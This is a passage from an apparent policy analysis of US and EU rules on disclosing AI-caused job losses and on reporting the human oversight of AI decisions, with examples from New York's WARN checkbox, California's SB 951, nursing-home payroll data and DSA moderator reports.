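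National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported that more than 160 companies had filed notices in the first year and none had ticked the box. They gave reasons such as the economy, bankruptcy, a sale or relocation of the business, or the end of a contract. On December 3, 2026, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) still reported no notices citing AI, but she describes the record as covering "the year since" the change, so her count may be no more recent than the National Law Review's.

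Employers' public announcements look very different. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Giella reports that, by the firm's count, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts. In the same period of 2025, they attributed 54,694 cuts to AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI.

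SkillSyncer, which tracks layoffs, had recorded 267 layoffs by July 1, 2026, and employers cited AI or automation as a contributing cause in 56% of them. When Gallup polled laid-off workers, only 1% gave AI as the main reason they lost their jobs.

| Count | Who gives the reason | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York WARN notices, first year | Employers, to the state | None of 160+ companies |
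| Gallup, published June 2026 | Laid-off workers | 1% of workers (main reason) |
| Challenger, January to November 2026 | Employers, in public | 21% of announced job cuts |
| SkillSyncer, to July 1, 2026 | Employers, in public | 56% of layoffs (contributing cause) |

These shares aren't strictly comparable. Challenger counts jobs, SkillSyncer counts layoff events of any size, and Gallup's workers had to choose one main reason. Laid-off workers may not know why their employer needed fewer people, and Gallup noted that its figure could miss cases where AI made a wider reorganisation possible. Even so, differences in method can't easily explain a range from zero to 56%.

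### Why nobody ticked the box

AI may have caused no mass layoffs in New York. It may well have caused few, because companies that replace people gradually, or by leaving posts empty, don't file WARN notices. Most of the first year's notices also date from 2025, when employers were blaming AI for far fewer cuts. But even a low rate would probably have led at least one company to tick the box. If technology had contributed to the layoffs at just 2% of the companies that filed, and those companies answered candidly, the chance that all 160 would leave the box empty would be about 4% (0.98^160). The box also covers automation in general, so a warehouse that laid off workers after installing robots, or a bank that closed branches because customers use its app, should have ticked it too.

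The state added the box to the form without amending the WARN statute, so employers couldn't be sure they had to answer. The state also didn't define "technological innovation or automation" or make clear whether technology had to be the only reason for a layoff or just one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs a personnel firm, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

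But confusion should produce mistakes in both directions. If 160 companies had only misunderstood the question, a few would have ticked the box when they didn't need to. Any mistakes were all omissions, which suggests that the companies had a reason to leave the box blank. A company that ticks it gives reporters, unions and its remaining staff a named technology to blame, and gets nothing in return. Fear of blame and the vague wording probably both contributed, since a lawyer could hardly call a blank answer to an undefined and perhaps optional question false.

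Companies may also exaggerate the role of AI in public, because investors would rather hear that software made workers unnecessary than that sales are weak. This could explain part of Challenger's total but not the unticked boxes, since a company would have had to tick the box whether or not it was telling its shareholders the truth. Gallup's 1% is consistent with such exaggeration, but equally consistent with ignorance among workers.

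A researcher could test most of this by comparing what companies tell shareholders with what they file in New York. If a company told shareholders that AI had let it cut staff, but left the box empty on its notice for the same cuts, the "no such layoffs" explanation fails for that company. A regulator could require any employer that publicly credits AI for a layoff to repeat the statement in its notice. This wouldn't establish whether AI caused the layoff, but it would stop companies from giving shareholders and the state different reasons.

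### New notice laws in California and Connecticut

California has gone much further than a checkbox. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill that became SB 951, policymakers lacked reliable data on when, where and how AI was contributing to layoffs and hiring freezes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), amends Cal-WARN, the state's layoff notice law. Cal-WARN requires owners of sites that have employed at least 75 people in the past year to give 60 days' notice before they close the site, move it 100 miles or more, or lay off 50 or more employees within 30 days.

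If AI or "other automated technology" caused one of these events "in whole or in substantial part", by replacing or automating jobs, the notice must now also give:

- the number, occupation and location of the layoffs substantially due to the technology
- the job functions that the technology will take over
- the type of AI system or other technology
- a statement at the top that the notice is for a technology displacement

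The state's Employment Development Department must publish a summary of these notices, and a statewide summary every quarter.

This corrects several faults in New York's question. The duty is in the statute, so employers can't treat it as optional. The law defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. It also covers other automated technology, so an insurer can't avoid reporting by arguing that its fraud model is just software. An employer that lays off 200 people can attribute 60 of the layoffs to AI, whereas New York's box would have applied to the whole notice.

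"Substantial" is still undefined. The chatbot in the support centre accounts for at least half of the lost jobs, which is substantial on any reading. If it had accounted for eight of the 80, the company could argue either way. It would also have more reason than before to argue that AI's role was not substantial, because otherwise a public document would label the job losses a technology displacement.

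The final law is also much narrower than earlier versions, as CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows. One draft would have required 90 days' notice before technology displaced 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was fewer. Later drafts cut the period to 60 days. The legislature then dropped the separate threshold, so an employer owes the AI information only when it already owes a Cal-WARN notice. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), from the employment law firm Littler, confirms that Cal-WARN's coverage, notice period and penalties haven't changed. An employer can therefore lay off 45 people every five weeks and never reach the state's threshold of 50 in 30 days, though federal law has its own rules for adding up layoffs. A Reuters legal analysis (2026) warned in August, while the bill was pending, that AI-related changes might not trigger Cal-WARN even where their cumulative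 effect was large.

The legislature also dropped a requirement, found in earlier drafts, that employers tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. One version applied where AI was "directly and primarily" responsible, and a later one only where AI was the whole cause. A company that hires fewer people because of AI could almost never say that AI was the whole cause, so the later version would probably have produced as few reports as New York's checkbox.

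The remaining hiring provision requires the Employment Development Department to study how AI affects hiring and report to the legislature by January 1, 2028. The report must include "one or more" of four things, among them recommendations for a hiring notice and a summary of existing research, so the department could comply with just a literature review. For the study, the law counts a halt in hiring if AI caused it "in whole or in part", a looser test than it applies to layoffs.

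It isn't certain when employers must start. Giella gives July 2027, but the text has no start date, and GovBuddy notes that most California laws take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them.

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in June 2026, took effect in October. As Giella describes it, employers' WARN notices must address whether the layoffs are connected to AI or other technological changes. "Connected" is an even looser test than California's, so employers should find it harder to justify answering "no". But like the laws in New York and California, the act covers only layoffs large enough to require a notice.

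Two other proposals would drop that limit. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would compile them in a public report. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026, and one of its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, said the data would cover hiring and retraining as well as layoffs. The act is the only one of these measures that would cover the government's own jobs.

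The other is a New York bill, the automation displacement protection act. According to National Law Review's article on the WARN question, it would cover employers with 50 or more full-time staff in the state. They would have to give notice when technology eliminated jobs, or cut hours by the equivalent of 25% of total working time, over twelve months. The longer period would make it much harder to stay under a threshold by spreading out the cuts. Affected workers would also get 90 days of continued work or pay, or a place in a retraining scheme. This would help them, but it would also make it more expensive for employers to admit that AI was responsible, so they would presumably do so less often.

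### New York's proposed annual report

New York's legislature has passed S8706-B, which its sponsors call the AI Labor Information Act. It would require employers to report once a year, whether or not they had laid anyone off. The Assembly approved its version 105 to 35 on June 3, 2026, and the Senate followed 38 to 22 the next day, according to PolicyRisk's *New York A 9581*. Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, and no decision had been publicly reported by early December. Her record gives little guidance. In November she acted on 61 other bills and vetoed 21, including one that would have made generative AI systems warn users about inaccurate answers (Clark, 2026, *Full list*).

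The text of the bill, from the New York State Senate (2026), covers any business entity "doing business in the state" that employs more than 50 people or is publicly traded. By March 1 each year, a covered business would have to give the Department of Labor estimates of:

- the employees displaced, or whose hours it reduced, because of AI
- the employees hired, or whose hours it increased, because of AI
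- the previously filled positions it decided not to fill because of AI

In each case, AI need only be responsible "in full or in part". Businesses would also describe how they use AI and how people oversee it. The department would publish totals by industry, location and business size within 120 days of the deadline.

The third estimate is the best part of the bill, because no US layoff notice covers vacancies. But it applies only to positions that someone once held. A growing company that uses AI to handle 30% more customers with the same staff would have nothing to report. The support centre, with its falling sales, would report more AI substitution than a fast-growing competitor that used the same chatbot to avoid hiring 50 people.

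The bill doesn't define AI or specify whether jobs outside New York count. A bank with 100,000 employees worldwide and 2,000 in New York could report on all of them or only the 2,000, because neither the 50-person threshold nor the three estimates mention where employees work. The department could clarify both points, since the bill requires it to design a standard form and lets it add requirements. If it doesn't, the statewide totals will mix worldwide and New York figures.

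The wording of New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026) changed in places as the bill moved through the legislature. The first version covered businesses with more than 100 employees and tied its estimates of jobs lost and gained to "increased use" of AI, which implied a comparison with the year before. The final version refers only to "use". A company that installed a chatbot in 2024 therefore has to decide whether it needed one fewer worker in 2026 because of the chatbot. It has to make the same judgment every year, with a less and less reliable idea of what the company would look like without the chatbot.

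The bill requires only totals to be published, so employers would not be publicly ranked by their estimates. That should make them more candid than they were on the WARN form. The bill's sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, also removed a proposed tax on companies that replaced workers with AI, which would have charged employers for every job they reported. But employers may still expect reporting to cause them trouble. In New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the Assembly sponsor, Harry Bronson, linked the bill to "standing up to predatory corporate practices". Personnel directors who read that will probably report the low end of their estimates.

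If Hochul signs, the first reports will be due on March 1, 2027 and will cover 2026. Companies would have to reconstruct most of the year from memory and records kept for other purposes. A job that AI replaced in January 2026 would appear in a published total about 18 months later.

### One site under each rule

Suppose a company has 500 employees at a site in New York. In one year, it introduces AI software for customer service and invoicing, lays off 40 people, cuts the hours of 50 others, and doesn't replace 70 who leave. It also ends a contract with a firm that supplied 90 customer service workers and hires 15 people to run the software. Assume that AI caused all these changes and that the company is willing to admit it.

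The company doesn't owe a New York WARN notice. The state requires one for a mass layoff only if it affects at least a third of the site's workers (about 167 here) or at least 250 people. Even if the company had cut the 50 people's hours deeply enough to count as job losses, the total would be 90, or 18% of the site. A California site wouldn't owe notice either, because 40 layoffs fall below the state's 50-worker threshold, although the 25-worker threshold in the earlier draft of SB 951 would have required notice.

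| Change at the site | New York WARN notice | California notice under SB 951 | Annual report under S8706-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people laid off | None | None | Part of 90 "displaced" or with reduced hours |
| 50 people's hours cut | None | None | Part of the same 90 |
| 70 people not replaced | None | None | 70 |
| 90 contract workers no longer needed | None | None | Not counted |
| 15 people hired to run the software | None | None | 15 |

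S8706-B would therefore reveal much that the notice laws miss, but the 90 combines people who lost their jobs with people who lost some of their hours. A site that laid off 85 people and cut the hours of five would report the same number. The department could fix this by putting the two counts on separate lines of its form.

Leaving out contract workers is a more serious gap because they are the largest group. The site needs 200 fewer people (40, 70 and 90), but its report omits the 90 contract workers because the bill counts only employees. The firm that supplied them may be a covered business itself, but it knows only that it lost a customer. If it had to file a WARN notice, it would truthfully give the end of a contract as the reason, as some employers did in New York's first year. Some of those 160 companies may have lost contracts to software without knowing it.

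### Reporting facts and estimating the cause

All of these rules require the employer to draw a conclusion about why jobs were lost. A regulator could instead ask only for facts that the employer can look up, and leave statisticians to work out the cause. For each occupation, a company would report its headcount and hours at the start and end of the year, how many people it hired and dismissed, how many quit, and how many contract workers it used. It would also list the tasks it uses AI for and when it started. The company in the example might report the figures below, assuming that nobody else joined or left.

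| Occupation | Start of year | Left or dismissed | Hired | End of year | Contract workers | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 200 | 75 (30 dismissed) | 0 | 125 | 90, then none | Answers calls, from March |
| Invoicing | 100 | 30 (10 dismissed) | 0 | 70 | None | Processes invoices, from June |
| Software and AI | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | None | None |
| All other work | 200 | 5 (none dismissed) | 0 | 195 | None | None |
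| Total | 500 | 110 (40 dismissed) | 15 | 405 | 90, then none | |

The table is more informative than the estimates under S8706-B, and the company doesn't have to decide what AI caused. It shows that the number of people doing customer service fell from 290 to 125 after the software arrived, while other work barely changed. It also shows the contract workers and the effect of not replacing people who left. A reader still wouldn't know whether calls had fallen too, as they did at the support centre.

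Statisticians would then compare companies. Suppose 300 insurers with 60,000 customer service staff start using chatbots in 2027, and 300 similar insurers don't. Staff numbers fall by 15% in the first group and by 5% in the second. By the same reasoning as in the British pay study, the chatbots caused the extra 10-point fall, or the loss of about 6,000 jobs. The comparison also captures jobs that companies never created, because an insurer that avoids hiring will add staff more slowly than its competitors.

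The estimate would be weaker than the British one, because insurers choose whether to buy chatbots, while a fixed threshold decided which British firms had to publish their pay gaps. Insurers that already planned to shrink may be more likely to buy chatbots, in which case some of the 6,000 jobs would have gone anyway. Researchers could check whether the two groups followed similar trends before 2027, but they would need several years of data, so collection should start early. The estimate could also be too low. If insurers with chatbots cut their prices and take customers from the rest, AI also caused part of the 5% fall in the second group.

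Employers could still manipulate the facts they report, for example by moving people into a new job title just before the end of the year or postponing the official start of an AI project. But a headcount can be checked against payroll records, while only the company knows what it would have done without AI.

The main limitation of this approach is that it can't supply a figure for a single company. It would show that chatbots had removed roughly 6,000 jobs at 300 insurers, but not how many each insurer had lost. That is enough for statisticians and for a legislature planning retraining programmes. Investors could read each company's table and draw their own conclusions, but workers would still need advance notice.

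Layoff notice laws could apply the same principle. SB 951 already requires useful facts, such as the occupations affected and the job functions that software will take over, but only after the employer has conceded that AI was a substantial cause. A state could require them in every layoff notice. The employer would list the occupations it is cutting and state whether it has started using software for any of those jobs' tasks in the past year, or plans to in the next. An employer that thinks the software had nothing to do with the layoffs could add a sentence saying so.

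### The objection that attribution is guesswork

Employers' groups and some policy researchers oppose New York's bill. The Business Council of New York State calls the required report "intensive" in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, though it accepts that the sponsor wants to monitor how work is changing. A more basic objection is that nobody can answer the bill's questions. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that most AI tools make workers more productive and don't directly replace them, except in clear cases such as chatbots replacing support agents. He expects inconsistent data because the bill doesn't separate the two effects.

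The support centre's four defensible answers show that Kertai is right about the inconsistency, but separating the two effects wouldn't fix it. Software that saves the insurer's claims handlers a quarter of their time is a productivity aid, but some of them could still lose their jobs if the company doesn't have more work to give them.

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, warns that without a standard way to measure these effects, the totals could lead lawmakers to "draw faulty conclusions". This is probably the strongest argument against S8706-B as written. If 2,000 companies report low numbers out of caution, the state will publish a small official total, and a legislator could cite it as proof that AI isn't eliminating New Yorkers' jobs. Legislators could already cite New York's empty checkboxes the same way. But this is an argument against collecting companies' opinions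 about causes, and it applies much less to collecting headcounts.

Frazier would have the state work with AI developers to get more timely information on how people use AI. Developers would know within days which tasks customers give their models, whereas an annual report takes months. But they don't know whether a customer then dismissed anyone. Their data could replace only the last column of the facts table, which employers would find hardest to fill in.

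A statistical agency could also survey a sample of companies and keep their answers confidential, which would avoid compulsory reports from every employer. The British pay study relied on a survey of this kind. California has taken a partial step in this direction. *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, describes an executive order that directs the Employment Development Department to report biannually on AI and hiring through 2027. The state's labour agency may also propose that employers disclose whether AI contributed to a workforce reduction.

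A confidential survey removes most of the fear of blame, since nobody can rank the respondents. It also costs much less than a universal report, and the agency can revise its questions every quarter as the technology changes. If 10% of employers have replaced jobs with AI, a random sample of 2,000 would put the share between about 8.7% and 11.3%. But split evenly across 20 industries, that sample has only 100 employers in each, and the estimate for an industry with the same 10% share could be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. New York's plan to publish results by industry, location and size would need a far larger sample.

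Confidentiality doesn't make it easier to know what would have happened without AI, so even a candid manager at the support centre would still have to choose between 40 and 50. Surveys are better suited to questions that managers can answer from experience, such as whether they postponed hiring for a job after adopting a tool, or whether people whose tasks the software now does moved to other work. The answers would help statisticians interpret the headcounts, particularly in judging whether companies that adopted AI were already planning to shrink.

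## Reporting the staff who oversee AI

A company can only estimate how many jobs AI replaced, but it can count the people who check its AI systems and record the hours they spend doing so. Oversight staffing should therefore be easier to report than job replacement. However, a company can describe its oversight truthfully without showing whether its reviewers have enough time to catch mistakes.

### Thirty-four seconds per decision

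Suppose a bank uses AI to decide 9,000 loan applications a day and tells its customers that a human reviews every decision. If it has 12 reviewers who each spend 7 hours a day on this work, they have about 34 seconds per decision. If a reviewer needs six minutes to read an application and check the applicant's income, the team can properly review 840 applications a day, or 9% of them. The bank could make the same statement to customers if it had 120 reviewers, who would have more than five and a half minutes for each application.

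Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the software. If they can agree with it in one click but need a manager's approval to reverse it, many will presumably agree. Even when reversing it is easy, people tend to rely too much on software that is usually right, a habit known as automation bias. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who complained that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking over it.

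### Six figures and how they can mislead

Six figures would give readers most of what the bank's statement leaves out. The table shows what the bank might report for each.

| Figure | The bank's answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours | 84 a day | May include meetings and other work |
| Share of decisions reviewed | 100% | May count any decision that someone clicked on |
| Decisions per reviewer | 750 a day | The average hides busy days and hard cases |
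| Training | 16 hours each | Measures attendance, whatever the subject |
| Power to stop the system | Yes | May depend on a manager's approval |
| Rate of overruling | 1% | May mean good AI or inattentive reviewers |

Reviewers have 34 seconds per decision only if they do nothing else. If they spend a quarter of their time on meetings and customers' complaints, they have 25 seconds. The software may also process applications at weekends. If applications arrive seven days a week and the reviewers work five, the same team has 420 hours for 63,000 decisions, or 24 seconds each, even with no other duties.

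Reviewing a high share of decisions can be worse than reviewing a low share. Suppose a rival has the same software, the same number of applications and also 12 reviewers, but they check 900 randomly chosen applications a day and spend 5.6 minutes on each. The rival would report reviewing 10% of decisions, and the bank would report 100%.

Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, or 450 a day. The rival's reviewers find all 45 errors in their sample, so they overrule 5% of the decisions they see. The bank's hurried reviewers find 90 of the 450 errors, so they overrule 1% of decisions. The bank corrects twice as many errors, but its overruling rate suggests an error rate one-fifth of the true one. The rival lets 405 errors through each day, but it knows that its software has a problem and can act on it.

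The overruling rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors the reviewers miss. A high rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers may be reversing good decisions out of habit or prejudice. The bank could estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch by adding applications with known errors to the queue. If it planted 200 and the reviewers caught 40, they would be catching about a fifth of errors, and 90 corrections a day would imply roughly 450 mistakes. If they caught 180, the 90 corrections would imply only about 100 mistakes, and the low overruling rate would mean that mistakes were rare. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases, but the catch rate would help readers most.

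A firm's reported training hours could cover how the model fails with self-employed applicants, or only data protection and fire safety. A yes-or-no answer on whether staff can stop the system is nearly useless. Readers would learn more from the job titles of those who can stop it without permission, and from how often anyone did so last year.

### Nursing homes before and after payroll records

US nursing homes offer the closest tested precedent for reporting such figures. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare health programme, gives each home between one and five stars, based partly on how many staff it has per resident. Until April 2018, CMS relied on each home's own report of its staffing for the two weeks before an inspection. KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* explains that homes could sometimes anticipate the inspectors and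 bring in more staff.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required CMS to collect payroll data instead. Nursing homes now submit each employee's daily hours from payroll and contract records that the government can audit. Each worker has a unique identifier, so researchers can follow individuals over time, as *Staffing Patterns in US Nursing Homes During COVID-19 Outbreaks* describes.

KFF Health News found that seven in ten of more than 14,000 nursing homes had lower staffing under the payroll method, with an average decrease of 12%. *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) compared the two sources for the year to March 2018. HealthDay (2019) reported that payroll hours were lower for every type of staff and every category of owner, so for-profit chains, for example, weren't the only homes to overstate staffing.

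The daily records suggest that some of the 12% gap wasn't false reporting. Staffing rose in the week before an inspection, peaked during it and fell afterwards, so a home that brought in extra staff and counted them honestly gave CMS an accurate figure for an unusual two weeks. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), Grabowski attributes the gap both to this peak and to self-reporting, but the comparison can't separate the two.

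CMS discouraged people from comparing the old and new figures, because the two methods cover different periods and record nurses' hours differently. An executive at the industry's trade association likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. These differences are a fair defence for an individual home accused of lying, but they do little to defend the old figures, which CMS used for the same purpose as the new ones and which led families who relied on them to believe that homes had more staff than they usually did.

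Payroll records also showed that fewer people worked on weekends. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found that staffing across about 15,650 homes was about 17% lower on weekends than on weekdays, and 38% lower for registered nurses. KFF Health News found smaller gaps: 11% for nurses who provide direct care and 8% for aides. Nurses in administrative jobs, who mostly work on weekdays, may explain part of the difference. The trade association argued that homes need fewer staff on weekends because there are fewer activities and more relatives visit. Stevenson replied that residents need dressing, bathing and feeding every day.

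An accurate average can hide poorly staffed days. Beechtree, a nursing home in Ithaca, New York, had a four-star staffing rating, and its payroll records broadly matched what it had reported before. Yet it had one aide for every eight residents on its best-staffed days and one for every 18 on its worst. Nationally, 54% of homes met the staffing level CMS expected less than a fifth of the time. Companies using AI should therefore report the time per decision on their busiest days as well as the average, because the average alone would hide the bank's weekends.

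CMS graded nursing homes against one another, so many kept their stars even though their payroll records showed fewer staff than they had reported. A ranking can't reveal an exaggeration that a whole industry shares. But CMS did penalize homes for missing data. In July 2018 it gave the lowest staffing rating to 1,387 of 15,616 homes because they had either gone without registered nurses too often or failed to prove that they hadn't, according to KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked*. Under the SEC's human capital rule, by contrast, a company that omits a figure gets the benefit of the doubt.

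Payroll reporting would work less well for AI oversight than for nursing. A nursing home's payroll records a nurse's hours because the home pays for them. A loan officer who spends two hours a day approving an AI system's decisions has one job title and one salary, so the payroll would show either a full-time reviewer or none. A better record is probably the review software's log of when someone opened and closed each case, though a log can't show whether the person was reading. Even with payroll data, some staff go uncounted. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* appears to concern short-term workers whom the official turnover measure misses.

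Outsiders also have fewer ways to notice a false figure about AI oversight than one about nursing home staffing. A loan applicant can't visit the bank and count the people who review its AI's decisions. At the Beechtree nursing home, by contrast, Stan Hugo counted the aides each time he visited his wife and compared his count with the staffing log in the lobby. One Sunday he saw two aides for 40 residents, half the home's official average.

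### Content moderators under the Digital Services Act

The European Union already requires some companies to publish staffing figures for work that people share with software. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year on the moderators who review users' posts. The platforms must give the number of moderators for each official EU language and describe their qualifications, training and support.

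The first reports came out by November 2023, and each company counted its moderators differently. Miller (2023), in *First Transparency Reports Under Digital Services Act Are Difficult to Compare*, noted that Google counted anyone who had reviewed at least ten YouTube videos in a language during the first half of the year. Some companies left languages off their lists, so readers couldn't tell whether they had no moderators for those languages or hadn't counted them. Even so, according to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), X reported at most two moderators whose primary language was Bulgarian, Dutch, Italian or Polish and more than 2,000 for English, a gap so large that it would remain under most definitions.

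Later reports were harder to interpret. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, collected figures from reports of late 2024 and early 2025 in its *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*. The table shows some of these figures.

| Moderators by language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 212 | 1,524 | 4,187 |
| Spanish | 3,110 | 531 | 543 |
| Portuguese | 2,088 | 160 | 264 |
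| German | 470 | 532 | 250 |
| Estonian | 6 | 17 | 10 |
| No particular language | None listed | None listed | 5,747 |

Meta appears to have 15 times as many moderators for Spanish as for English, but its figures include people who review posts from outside the EU, and most Spanish speakers live in Latin America. YouTube's largest group of moderators reviews material that they can judge without knowing a particular language, such as adult images, or material whose language YouTube can't identify.

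Headcounts alone don't establish INACH's claim that the tables make it obvious how little capacity there is for smaller languages. Meta's German figure amounts to about five moderators per million people in Germany and Austria, and its Estonian figure to about four per million people in Estonia. Hours of coverage support the complaint better. A week has 168 hours, so six people working 40 hours each can keep one Estonian speaker on duty around the clock, with little to spare for holidays or a sudden surge of posts.

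The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since standardized the definitions. Platforms must report moderators as full-time equivalents and list employees and contractors separately. A moderator counts toward a language only at level B2 (upper intermediate) or above. Someone who speaks three languages counts once under each but only once in the total. The largest platforms first used the new template for the second half of 2025. The Commission announced in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that readers could now "easily compare" the volume of moderation decisions across platforms.

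Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first of these reports from eight large social media platforms and found problems with all of them. X reported more moderators who were proficient in English than it had moderators. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators with no particular language and didn't explain what they did. Meta counted all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it, and still included some who handled posts from outside the EU. The new definition covers everyone who could review a post in English, whether or not they do, so a reader who compared Meta's figure with the 212 in its earlier report might wrongly conclude that it had hired thousands of English speakers.

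More seriously, platforms gave inconsistent answers about whether a human took part at all. They report automated moderation twice, as totals in these reports and case by case in a public EU database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their totals but marked no case in the database as fully automated. Pinterest also reported far more full automation in its totals than in its database entries. X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, although it had acted on the posts almost instantly. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is right, and suspect that platforms interpret "partially automated" differently. A rule that made the bank report the share of decisions it reviews would need to define "reviewed" much more tightly, for example by counting a decision only if someone opened the application before approving it.

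Readers can't do the 34-second calculation for a platform either, because platforms report the restrictions they imposed and the notices they received, but not the number of posts their moderators examined. Facebook reported 538,826 removals for hate speech in the period INACH examined, and software made 386,892 of them (72%) without human review. People were presumably involved in the other 152,000, but moderators also examine posts and leave them up, and the removal count excludes those.

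The template is also weakest on how good the reviewers are. Platforms must publish accuracy figures for their software, but reporting the accuracy of human reviewers is optional. Platforms describe reviewers' qualifications and training in text boxes of up to 5,000 characters, which they can fill with boilerplate.

### The EU AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of company. It regulates "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system, and imposes extra duties on them if the system is high-risk. High-risk uses include deciding who gets a loan or a job, so the bank would be covered. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Amendments in 2026 did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's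 *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

Under a separate article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

These duties cover training and the power to overrule or stop the system, but they don't mention time. A regulator could argue that reviewers with 34 seconds per decision lack the "necessary support". The bank could answer that the law sets no minimum and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. That freedom is sensible, since screening job applications and reading X-rays need different amounts of checking. This is a good reason not to set a universal staffing minimum, but it doesn't explain why the bank's ratio should be private.

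Deployers don't have to publish any staffing figures. The only annual report Article 26 requires covers searches for criminal suspects using remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, and it goes to the authorities. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months and cooperate with regulators, so an inspector could probably work out the 34-second figure, but customers couldn't.

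The oversight duties also don't apply yet. Lenders would have had to comply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The regulation also weakened a general duty on companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now need only take measures to support that understanding.

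### New York's open question

If the governor signs S8706-B, New York employers will have to report on their oversight nine months before the AI Act's duties begin, and for every use of AI, not only high-risk ones. But the New York State Senate's text of the bill requires only "information regarding any human oversight" and a list of measures for "oversight, risk reduction, or other protections". It doesn't define oversight or require a number of people or hours.

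The bank could comply by writing "Trained staff review every lending decision." A competitor with no reviewers could write that it regularly monitors its systems. The Department of Labor can't total written descriptions, so at best it could publish a count of the companies that mention a human reviewer. If it reported that 94% of employers have human oversight, legislators would be reassured, even though that figure would include the bank.

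The department could fix much of this when it designs the standard form. The bill already requires information on the "frequency and length" of AI use. For software that makes decisions, the form could define this as the number of decisions in the busiest and the average week, and ask for reviewers' hours in the same weeks. The department could then divide the hours by the decisions and publish the median review time per decision for lenders, insurers and hospitals. Employers would need a separate line for each use, because a bank that also drafts emails with AI would otherwise combine loan decisions with emails that nobody needs to review.

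The department would have a reasonable basis for asking for this much, because the bill introduces its list of facts about AI use with the phrase "including but not limited to". Employers might object that its power to add requirements covers only the "hiring and business impacts" of AI, and that a reviewer's workload is neither. Customers still wouldn't see their own bank's ratio, but the state's banking regulator could ask each lender how it compares with the median.

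## Reporting the risks of AI in use

Even if the bank with 12 reviewers published their hours and caseload, outsiders would not learn how often its AI refuses loans to people who should get them. Such errors are a deployment risk, which Item 105, the SEC's general rule on material risks, already covers. Far more companies write about AI under that item now than in 2020, and researchers have started to compare the companies' warnings with what went wrong.

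### Which AI risks companies mention

The share of companies that mentioned AI among the risks in their 10-Ks rose from 4% to 43% between 2020 and 2024, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". They read a random 385 of the matches and found only two that weren't about AI.

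In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. This can be honest, because a company may be worried about AI that other people use. *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* (Sherman and Lewin, 2025) quotes a Goldman Sachs filing which warned that cybercriminals' use of AI "may increase the frequency and severity of cybersecurity attacks". This warning gives no information about the AI that Goldman Sachs itself uses. The 43% therefore probably overstates how many companies reported risks from their own use of AI.

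Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read 444 risk sentences from 50 companies: the ten largest technology firms, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk but did not mention it in their business description. Legal risks, such as new regulation, came up most often, followed by the risk of falling behind competitors. Some companies mentioned fraud, bias or unreliable systems, but none mentioned job losses from AI. The researchers judged that all three groups relied on boilerplate, but the study didn't measure how much.

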